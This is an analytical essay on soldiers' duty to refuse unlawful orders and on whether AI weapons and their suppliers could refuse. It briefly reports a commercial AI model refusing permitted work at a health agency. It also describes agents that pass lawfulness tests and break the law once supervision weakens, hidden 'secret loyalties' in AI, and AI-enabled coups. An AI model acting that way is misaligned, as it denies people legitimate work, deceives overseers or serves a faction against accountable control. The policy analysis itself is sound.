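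A soldier who obeys an unlawful order also takes a risk. Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, which War on the Rocks quotes, makes obedience a defense unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Together, the rules work like this:

| The order is | If she obeys | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offense | Guilty of disobedience |
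| Unlawful, but not plainly | She has a defense, unless she knew | No offense, if she can persuade the judge |
| Plainly unlawful | Guilty of any crime she commits | No offense |

The best-known case in the bottom row is Lieutenant William Calley's. A court-martial convicted him of murdering 22 infants, children, women and old men at My Lai, South Vietnam, on 16 March 1968 (Quinn, 1973, *United States v. Calley*). Calley said his captain had ordered the killings, but the captain denied it. The court held that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam would have known such an order was illegal.

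The judges in *United States v. Calley* disagreed about the test itself. Chief Judge Darden thought it too strict for combat, partly because it punishes people whose training inclines them to obey. Judge Duncan, in a separate opinion, defended it as a long-standing rule written by people who knew that disobedience ruins an army.

Some Americans at My Lai did refuse. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between US soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they attacked, and had the villagers flown to safety. Both Thompson and the soldiers who kept shooting could see who was about to die.

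### The lawmakers' video

On 18 November 2025 Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic members of Congress released a video telling service members "you can refuse illegal orders". They named no particular order, but the administration was then bombing boats that it said carried drugs and sending National Guard troops into Democratic-led cities. US military officials, including the head of Southern Command, and allies such as the UK had questioned the legality of the boat strikes, according to *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026).

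President Trump accused the six lawmakers of "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" On 5 January 2026, Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could cut his retirement rank and pay. Federal prosecutors also sought to indict the six, but a grand jury refused on 10 February. On 12 February, Judge Richard Leon blocked the proceedings against Kelly on the grounds that they were retaliation for protected speech (Cole, 2026, *Judge says Pete Hegseth is unlawfully retaliating against Sen. Mark Kelly*).

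In his censure letter, Hegseth did not deny that troops must refuse "patently illegal orders", but he accused Kelly of encouraging them to refuse particular operations that were lawful. Rizzo's *Judge halts Hegseth's bid to punish Sen. Kelly for video message* reports that Kelly's lawyers replied that he had described an established principle, and that they cited a 2016 speech by Hegseth himself. So the two sides agree that the duty exists but disagree about whether Kelly was urging troops to disobey lawful orders.

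The government appealed, and a three-judge panel in Washington heard the case on 7 May 2026. The government's lawyer conceded that Kelly never used the words "disobey lawful orders", according to Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. Two judges seemed ready to rule for Kelly, while the third showed some sympathy for the government. Leon's injunction still barred Hegseth from punishing Kelly then.

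The appeal mainly concerns whether a 1974 Supreme Court decision that let the military punish an active-duty officer for his speech also covers retired officers, according to Reason's *D.C. Circuit Seems Disinclined To Let Pete Hegseth Punish a Senator* (2026). It won't decide when troops must refuse an order, but it could affect how freely experienced officers discuss the subject. Former senior military officials told Leon's court that many veterans had already stopped commenting on public matters because they feared retaliation.

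### How many people does an illegal order need?

A leader who wants to use an army illegally needs many people to cooperate, because even dictators now depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this need. If machines did the work of both groups, a head of state could seize power without persuading many people to join him. Davidson et al. are most concerned about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

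There are good historical examples of people getting in the way:

- In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin in support of Wolfgang Kapp. Workers went on strike, senior officials refused to cooperate, and his government collapsed within days.
- In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to keep Algeria French. President de Gaulle told soldiers over the radio not to obey them, many conscripts followed his instructions, and the revolt failed.
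- In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of the KGB's Alpha Group, an elite assault unit, declined to lead the attack, and the coup failed.

But people can also refuse for bad reasons. Kapp's troops had reached Berlin partly because most of the army's senior commanders would not defend the elected government against them. Leaders can sometimes replace those who refuse. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army into Beijing to enforce martial law. The authorities removed and imprisoned him, and the unit went in under other officers.

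A leader can find three people willing to carry out an order far more easily than twenty. If each person independently has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the chance that all twenty comply is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. With three people, the chance that all comply is about 73 percent. Twenty people probably offer less protection than this calculation implies, because real people influence each other, leaders choose loyal subordinates, and one refusal may not stop a plan.

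Today's drones don't remove this limit, because people still have to arm, fuel, repair and launch them. But those people may know much less about the attack than an infantryman does. A mechanic who prepares fifty drones in the morning may not know where they will fly that night.

This also affects the legal duty to refuse. Suppose a colonel wants to kill the people of a village that sheltered his enemies. If he tells a platoon to shoot them, the order is as plainly illegal as the one Calley claimed to have received. With autonomous munitions, he could instead ask one analyst to mark the village as an enemy camp, another to add its residents' phones to a target list, and an operator to launch at 03:00. Each request might look routine. The operator would probably have a defense under Rule 916(d), because a person of ordinary sense would not have known what she was helping to do. The colonel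 would still be guilty of murder, but nobody else would have had a clear reason to refuse.

The munition itself has no duty to refuse anything. The military code applies to people, so a court-martial cannot try a machine for obeying.

### Building machines that refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing the machine itself to refuse. It distinguishes two kinds of AI agent that are loyal to their principal, the person they work for. An "AI henchman" follows the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. A law-following AI refuses to break certain important laws even if its principal would face no consequences.

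In one hypothetical example set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military hacking agents to assassinate her opponent. She sends the order through an AI adviser that can pass her commands directly down the chain of command, a feature meant for crises in which nobody can reach the Secretary of Defense. The agents take over the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier would have had a duty to disobey, even if the president were immune from prosecution, but the agents have no such duty, and the threat of prison or a lawsuit would not deter them.

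O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. Before the government could deploy an agent in sensitive work, the agent would have to pass a test of whether it follows the law. They think punishment after the event would be too weak, because officials and the government itself are often immune from lawsuits. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) says officials should verify that an agent will obey the law "even when instructed not to".

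O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to read and reason about laws much as lawyers do, so their proposal does not require programmers to turn every statute into code. They report that GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly in 82 percent of cases on one benchmark, though language models recalled the rules correctly only 59 percent of the time. These results date from 2023 and are a poor guide to current models.

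A weapon may have more difficulty getting the facts right than knowing the law. A munition could apply the rule against attacking civilians perfectly and still classify the colonel's village as an enemy camp because of misleading data. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote mainly about agents that do office work on computers, which can search for more information or consult a lawyer. A cheap munition cut off from its base can do neither. The proposal therefore seems better suited to the planning software at headquarters, which could detect that the new "camp" was a village last week and that the targets' phones belonged to families.

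O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge a technical problem, which is that nobody can yet guarantee that an advanced AI system will keep to the constraints its designers intended. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds legal precedents for giving duties to something that is not a full legal person, but is more doubtful about the engineering. An agent might behave lawfully during tests and break the law once supervision weakens, so passing a test before deployment would prove little without monitoring afterwards.

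The idea is still at the research stage. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not meant to present a consensus.

### The Pentagon's position

In the NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". The official added that a human operator has always been in the loop under Directive 3000.09, although the directive does not require a human in the loop.

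The department has a good reason for its view. A court can punish a colonel but not a program, and a colonel who could blame the program might take less care. Soldiers who relied on the software to catch illegal orders might also stop looking for them.

But the Pentagon could hold the colonel fully responsible and still buy software that refused to attack the village. Its position therefore supports keeping people accountable, but it is a weak argument against building refusal into machines.

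### Would a refusing weapon undermine civilian control?

A weapon that could refuse orders from elected leaders might weaken civilian control of the armed forces. The German commanders of 1920 show that this danger is real. Yet American soldiers already have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders, and few people regard that duty as a threat to civilian control. The conscripts in Algeria strengthened civilian control by disobeying their generals. A weapon that refused only what a soldier must refuse would take no lawful power away from the president.

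This reply depends on who decides what is lawful. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law, but worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing to have the agent predict how a court would rule. However, many rules that bind the executive never come before a court, as the treatment of New's deployment suggests. If a court did rule, one judge's mistake could change the behavior of every agent at once, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest referring such disputes to a panel of randomly chosen judges.

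The executive branch could also supply the interpretation. The president has the power to interpret the law for the executive branch, usually through the Attorney General and Justice Department lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require agents to reject the president's interpretation. If agents had to accept it, a president could authorize almost any attack by finding a lawyer willing to approve it. But allowing agents to reject it would let software overrule an elected official on questions where honest lawyers disagree.

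The boat strikes show how hard this would be. The administration insisted they were lawful, but some allies and military officials doubted it. A weapon designed to follow the administration's view would have attacked the boats, while one designed to predict a court's decision would have had little basis for a prediction.

It seems best to leave such disputes to people and have machines refuse only plain crimes, such as killing prisoners or deliberately attacking civilians. Congress could define these crimes in a statute, so that a president could not change the list alone. This would roughly match the standard in Calley's case. It would not stop every illegal order, but neither does soldiers' duty to refuse, since they have a defense when an order's illegality isn't obvious.

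An objector to the earliest version, *Law-Following AI 1*, argued that encoding human preferences would be better than encoding laws, since an AI with good preferences would follow the good laws anyway. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant AI to follow every law, and that most people would rather live among agents that obeyed some rules than among agents that ignored them all. A further reason to prefer law for weapons is that a legislature enacts it in public, whereas a weapon acting on moral preferences would follow whatever its designers had chosen.

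### Mistakes in combat

A weapon designed to refuse unlawful orders might hold its fire if it misidentified an enemy battery as a hospital, even while the battery shelled friendly troops. An enemy could also cause refusals deliberately by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks, much as the armored carriers at the bridge escaped by driving among refugees. Soldiers would not all misjudge an order in the same way, but thousands of weapons may run the same software, so one mistake could stop them all from firing.

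A legal check would add risk for little benefit in a ship's missile interceptors, but the case for one is much stronger when a weapon can select people as targets and its commander has hours to plan the attack. Software could also raise an objection at the planning stage, when a mistaken refusal would cause a delay rather than the loss of a ship.

Another safeguard is to let a person overrule the machine and to record who did it. That would correct mistaken refusals, but only if the person was independent of whoever gave the order. If the colonel who gave the order could overrule the software himself, its refusal would hardly constrain him.

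O'Keefe and colleagues say that perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that testing agents for lawfulness could slow the government's adoption of AI. They are optimistic that careful rules could avoid this, but admit that nobody has worked those rules out.

### Keeping people who can refuse

Governments could instead require a person's consent at the steps where a refusal would matter most, and still use AI widely. O'Keefe and colleagues briefly consider the broader step of banning government AI agents or severely restricting them. They are skeptical because agents could improve public services and may be needed to supervise other AI systems, and because rival states will be tempted to use them whatever the United States does.

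The Senate's defense bill moves slightly in this direction. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not explain what that judgment involves. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the bill's AI provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 directive, also thinks Congress could help by protecting the human role in decisions to use force.

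A more specific rule could allow only an officer outside the commander's unit to release an autonomous weapon that may select people as targets, much as missile officers must act before a nuclear launch. The rule could also require her approval for any change that added people to the target list or extended the search into a town. She would need to see the whole plan, including where the target data came from, because if she saw only a launch request, she would know no more than the operator in the colonel's plot.

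Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing control of the technology as well. They want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and developers to audit their systems for "secret loyalties", meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person or group. These measures would help where a human check could not, because an officer's refusal to release the drones is useless if hidden instructions make them obey someone else.

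A few releasing officers would still be easier to select for loyalty than a whole army. They could also start approving requests without checking them after months of seeing only legitimate ones. Like any other soldier, an officer who refused an order that was not plainly illegal would have to prove at her court-martial that it was unlawful, probably with records kept by the commander who gave it.

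## May the company that supplies the AI restrict it or switch it off?

A company that supplies AI to a military may be able to restrict the AI or switch it off, although no military text gives the company that power. The company is unelected and, unlike a releasing officer, takes no orders from a commander.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the language model Claude, went to court over limits of this kind. Claude is general-purpose software, but the two sides disagreed about whether the military could use it in weapons that kill without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the facts.

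### Contracts, training and access

A supplier can write limits into its contract. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". The company had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not see how the department used Claude. If Anthropic had found out that the department had broken the terms, it could have ended the contract or sued.

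A supplier can also train a model to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Refusals that come from training are part of the model, so they work even on a secret network that the company cannot reach.

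Finally, a supplier may control access and updates. If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can cut a customer off at any time. But Anthropic could not access, change or shut down the department's version of Claude once the department or a contractor had installed it. Anthropic also could not patch it like ordinary software, so it had to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers tested before use. Anthropic still decided how to train the next version and whether to supply it.

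### The department's demand

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

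Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the two bans in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address.

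On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise, the department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on defense supplies, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

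Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "we are very close here". On 5 March, or 6 March according to the appeals court, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

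The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in the uses Anthropic had prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. But Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after a senior review, and the Secretary can rewrite the directive. Anthropic's contract terms would still have bound the department if it had changed its mind.

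Other suppliers were more willing. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department said they had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". Amodei was describing a competitor, and Lin's order does not set out OpenAI's terms. Under Hegseth's January instruction, though, any company signing a new AI contract should have to accept "any lawful use".

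### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because only the federal appeals court in Washington can review a designation under one of the statutes. Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while her case continued. On 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing, stressing that the country was in "an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The two courts' final rulings also differed.

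| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Judges | Lin | Katsas and Rao, with Henderson dissenting |
| Statute | Section 3252 of title 10, enacted in 2010 | Section 4713 of title 41, from a 2018 law on supply chains |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No |
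| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider ban unlawful | Exclusion from the department's supply chain lawful |

Michael had written in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had the technical means to do this, and later stopped relying on the claim. It also conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. Lin saw no reason to expect this from a company that had openly stated its limits and offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

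The appeals court thought an AI product could pose a supply-chain risk even if its supplier had no kill switch. Under the 2018 law, such risks include the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulation. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Keeping an old version would not solve the problem, because the department could not use AI that remained "trapped in amber".

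Katsas found it reasonable for the department to worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on the refusals at an agency and on Anthropic's objection that a military operation had breached its terms.

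The refusals and the operation are both fairly weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat. The refusals came from the commercial version. Lin found that an Anthropic executive had "questioned" Claude's use in the operation, but that the company did nothing to stop it and Amodei told the department he had no objection. Media reports connected the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. However, a supplier that can train a model to refuse one task can train it to refuse others, and the appeals court only had to decide whether the department's fear was reasonable.

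Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like sabotage and the statute's other examples. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could cover any online software provider that can cut off a customer for not paying, or any developer that can send updates. That reading would make ordinary commercial arrangements a reason to exclude almost any software company.

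The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, since the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. They are much harder to reconcile on why the government acted. Michael's memo supports both explanations, because in it Michael complains about both Anthropic's contract terms and the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The department can therefore keep excluding Anthropic's products from its own systems and from its contractors' work on its contracts. A permanent injunction from Lin's court still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government urged it to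 refuse on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

Neither ruling requires a company to sell AI without limits. Lin emphasized that the department may choose any supplier it likes. The dispute was over what else the government may do to a company that refuses its terms.

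### NSPM-11's answer

Trump signed NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, on 5 June, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider Anthropic's exclusion. Section 2(c) directs national security agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions, or prevent its use. The agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

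The memorandum's wording leaves it unclear whether government approval would let a company disable a system or only modify it. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the exception for approval to both. That is the more sensible reading, since the government might want a supplier's help to shut down a system that an enemy had taken over.

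Agencies may enforce the rule "through contractual clauses or other means". A contractual clause can only forbid a company to use a kill switch, but section 2(c) requires that the company not have the capability at all. To follow section 2(c) literally, an agency would have to run the software where the supplier could not reach it, as the department already did with Claude.

Section 2(c) clearly rules out a remote shut-off, but it is less clear about other kinds of limits. If a model already refused certain tasks when it was delivered, nobody has disabled it, and the government arguably approved the refusals by testing and buying it. But one could also say that the company prevented those uses. A contract term that forbids a task leaves the model able to do it, so the company has a legal claim but no technical capability to stop the task.

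The rule also covers only companies and adversaries. It does not address the dismissed official who could ground the drones with his old password.

Section 3(b) requires the Secretary and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. This applies to subcontractors too. An agency can terminate a contract for default, if the company has broken it, or for convenience, even if the company has done nothing wrong. A single refusal should not be enough to trigger section 3(b), but the memorandum does not specify how many would be.

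Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where they need a company for national security, for example to test systems or share intelligence about threats. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress, and it does not specify whether they can renew a waiver.

The government may well need these waivers. In April, while the department was excluding Anthropic, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

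Section 3(b) also cannot make a company train the next version of its model. If a supplier stopped providing new versions, the old one would keep working but gradually fall behind. NSPM-11 therefore directs agencies to bring in models from several vendors. This makes the military less dependent on any one company and makes a company's refusal easier to ignore.

### Should a company have this power?

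The government has a strong democratic argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. A company could also change its terms after a change of owner, or use them to favor one party, and it may not know enough to judge an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its bans. If that account is right, the arrangement would be dangerous for a unit under attack.

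Supporters of the government's position still accept some limits on it. Thayer (2026) criticizes Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded. But he agrees that courts may review national security decisions and that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business". The department itself asked only for lawful uses, which is a real limit, though the executive usually decides for itself what is lawful.

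The strongest argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a president cannot change a company's contract without its agreement, whereas he can replace a general, ask a different lawyer for an opinion and have the Secretary rewrite Directive 3000.09. Retired senior officers and former service secretaries supported Anthropic in the appeals court, as did some OpenAI and Google employees writing in a personal capacity.

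Anthropic conceded that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said it had never objected to particular operations. It claimed that it could decide in advance what to sell, which is much narrower than claiming a right to approve attacks.

A supplier's limit is a fairly weak check. The executive could not remove Anthropic's terms unilaterally, but it could drop Anthropic as a supplier, and OpenAI announced its deal the same day. A refusal works only if other good suppliers also refuse or if replacing the product takes a long time. It can still draw public attention to a plan. If Anthropic had signed, Parnell might never have said publicly that the department did not want autonomous weapons without human involvement.

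A supplier would also be badly placed to stop the colonel who wants to destroy a village. Anthropic could not see the department's requests to Claude, so it would not have noticed the plot. To notice it, the company would have to monitor military operations, which would create a serious security risk and give private employees a great deal of power.

It seems reasonable to forbid remote kill switches, because a company that used one during a battle could get soldiers killed without understanding the situation, and a hacker might also use it. Restrictions stated openly in the contract are much easier to defend, because the department knows about them before it buys and can choose another supplier. Training the AI to refuse some orders is acceptable if the company discloses the refusals and the department can test them, particularly if they cover only obvious crimes that a soldier would also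 have to refuse to commit.

Congress could do more than any supplier by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Those limits would apply to every company's products, and no chief executive or Secretary of Defense could drop them unilaterally.

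## How easily can the executive waive, rewrite or rescind its own rules?

A Secretary of Defense can avoid the limits in Directive 3000.09 without violating it. The Deputy Secretary can waive its main safeguard for a particular weapon, either official can sign a new edition, and the president can withdraw related White House policies. Congress has passed three laws on the subject since 2023, all of which require the department to report what it does.

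### Waiving the review

Paragraph 4.2 of the Department of Defense directive sets out the waiver in one sentence. In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who between them carry out the senior review may ask the Deputy Secretary to waive that review.

The option to request a waiver weakens each reviewer's veto. Suppose the Vice Chairman refuses to approve a tank-hunting munition because it keeps mistaking tractors for tanks. The Under Secretary for Policy, who wants the munition, can then ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver. Paragraph 4.2 does not rule out a request after a refusal, and the Deputy Secretary does not have to hear the Vice Chairman's reasons. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering has no vote on fielding but may also request a waiver of the fielding review.

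The paragraph does not define "urgent military need" or set a time limit on the waiver. It does not require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons or publish the decision, and it does not provide for a review after the emergency ends. A waiver granted for a two-week battle could therefore still be in force years later.

A waiver covers the three approvals and the reviewers' checklist. The duties to test the weapon, train its operators and have lawyers review it still apply, because they also appear in parts of the directive that paragraph 4.2 does not cover. But three offices no longer check that these duties have been carried out. That check is probably most useful in an emergency, when people are under pressure to skip steps.

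The executive still needs some power to waive reviews. An enemy might shell a port from launchers that move every five minutes, and the only weapon able to find them might be a prototype that reviewers have not yet seen. Few people would want the port's defenders to wait for a review before using it.

But an emergency power can have limits. NSPM-11's waivers for uncooperative suppliers last at most a year and require a written report. The executive has therefore put tighter conditions on keeping an uncooperative software supplier than on fielding an autonomous weapon without the senior review.

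The Department of Homeland Security recently gave its chief AI officer an even broader power. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, he may waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, as long as the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. But he must consult other officials and document his technical and operational reasons, which paragraph 4.2 does not require of the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

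### Rewriting the directive

Deputy secretaries of defense signed both main editions of Directive 3000.09, Ashton Carter in 2012 and Kathleen Hicks in 2023. The directive has no section on how to amend it. The department normally circulates a draft among its offices and lawyers before signature, but the Secretary can shorten this internal procedure. Federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts military functions, so the public has no right to see a draft. Congress does not vote on the directive either.

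The executive used this freedom little at first, and more than ten years passed between the two editions. NSPM-11 now requires a yearly review, which need not lead to any change but gives each Secretary a regular occasion to make one.

The White House memorandum covers much more than weapons. It sets out four policies for the military and the intelligence agencies:

- Adoption: find uses for AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".
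- Adaptation: use commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and build systems in-house where commercial ones are unsuitable.
- Assurance: make sure that the systems are reliable, controllable and lawful, and that no supplier can switch them off.
- Accountability: do not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible for this.

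Section 3(a) of the memorandum orders an update to Directive 3000.09. The new edition should be consistent with the four policies and ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The Secretary could satisfy this by adding a paragraph on the chain of command and leaving the rest alone. He could also abolish the senior review if he decided it was an unnecessary barrier. The memorandum does not require him to keep the review or to publish the new edition.

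The memorandum's deadlines are in an odd order. The Secretary had to update the weapons directive, which is largely about testing, by 3 September, but he and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to propose standard methods for testing AI.

No new edition had become public by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The simplest explanation is that the department is late, but the Secretary may have signed a new edition and kept it from the public, as the department did with its targeting publication in April. If so, he would have had to tell the defense committees within 30 days, but they would not have had to tell anyone else. Unless he has signed a new edition, the 2023 edition is still in force.

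Since NSPM-11 creates no enforceable rights, only the president can hold the Secretary to the deadline.

### Senator Gallego's questions

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) was worried that a 90-day rewrite would leave too little time to study the risks of any change. He asked for answers by 26 June to six sets of questions, which in short were:

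1. How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, whether from autonomous weapons or from software that recommends targets?
2. Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use accidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied territory?
3. How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates a weapon into killing friendly troops or civilians?
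4. What protects civilians in the countries that host US forces?
5. Has the department told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory or passing through it, and how regularly does it do so?
6. Who is responsible for limiting civilian harm from these systems, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's drone organization, have its own staff for this?

His most original argument concerns the second question. If an American drone killed villagers near a base abroad, the host government might close the base or its airspace. An adversary who knew this would have a reason to cause such an accident, perhaps by feeding false data to a weapon the department had fielded in a hurry. That risk gives even a Secretary who cares only about military power a reason to test carefully.

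But the letter barely covers who holds power under the directive. It includes no questions about whether the three approvals will remain, who will be able to waive them, or whose orders a weapon must accept.

Gallego told NOTUS the following week that he had not heard back. An individual senator cannot compel a reply, but a committee can issue a subpoena. His party will control the committees from 3 January 2027, and according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon. He may then be able to get his questions asked by a committee, which the department would find harder to ignore.

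### Rescinding a policy in one sentence

Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance". President Biden issued that memorandum, the *National Security Memorandum on AI*, in October 2024. The memorandum's most specific safeguards were in a framework for managing AI risks that the White House published the same day.

The framework prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to take humans out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Agencies also could not use AI to estimate the civilian casualties of a planned strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, ensure that people could oversee it, and list these uses every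 year.

The "associated guidance" in NSPM-11 almost certainly refers to the framework, though the memorandum does not name it. Directive 3000.09 remained in effect because it is the department's own policy, and Trump ordered an update without canceling the old text.

The loss therefore matters most for software outside the directive, such as a program that planners use to estimate how many civilians live near a target. The framework's rule on casualty estimates covered such a program. If the program estimates four residents where there are forty, the commander may approve a strike he would otherwise have refused.

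In place of the framework, NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance, requires "rigorous" testing, and directs two government bodies to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. But the ban on unlawful surveillance only repeats existing law, while the framework listed specific uses that agencies had to avoid. The rescission also left a gap, because it took effect when Trump signed the memorandum and the new policy was not due for another 90 days.

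Critics and neutral observers agree that the change gives governance less priority. The privacy organization EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first.

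Still, Trump used an ordinary presidential power. Biden had issued his memorandum without a vote in Congress, and it lasted about nineteen months. The next president can rescind NSPM-11 just as quickly, including the parts many people would want to keep, such as its requirement that AI be controllable.

### What Congress has added

The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions that are already law. The proposals for fiscal year 2027 are not.

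| Provision | What it would do or does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, defense act for 2024 | The Secretary must notify the defense committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain it | Law |
| Section 1066, defense act for 2025 | He must report every year, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Law |
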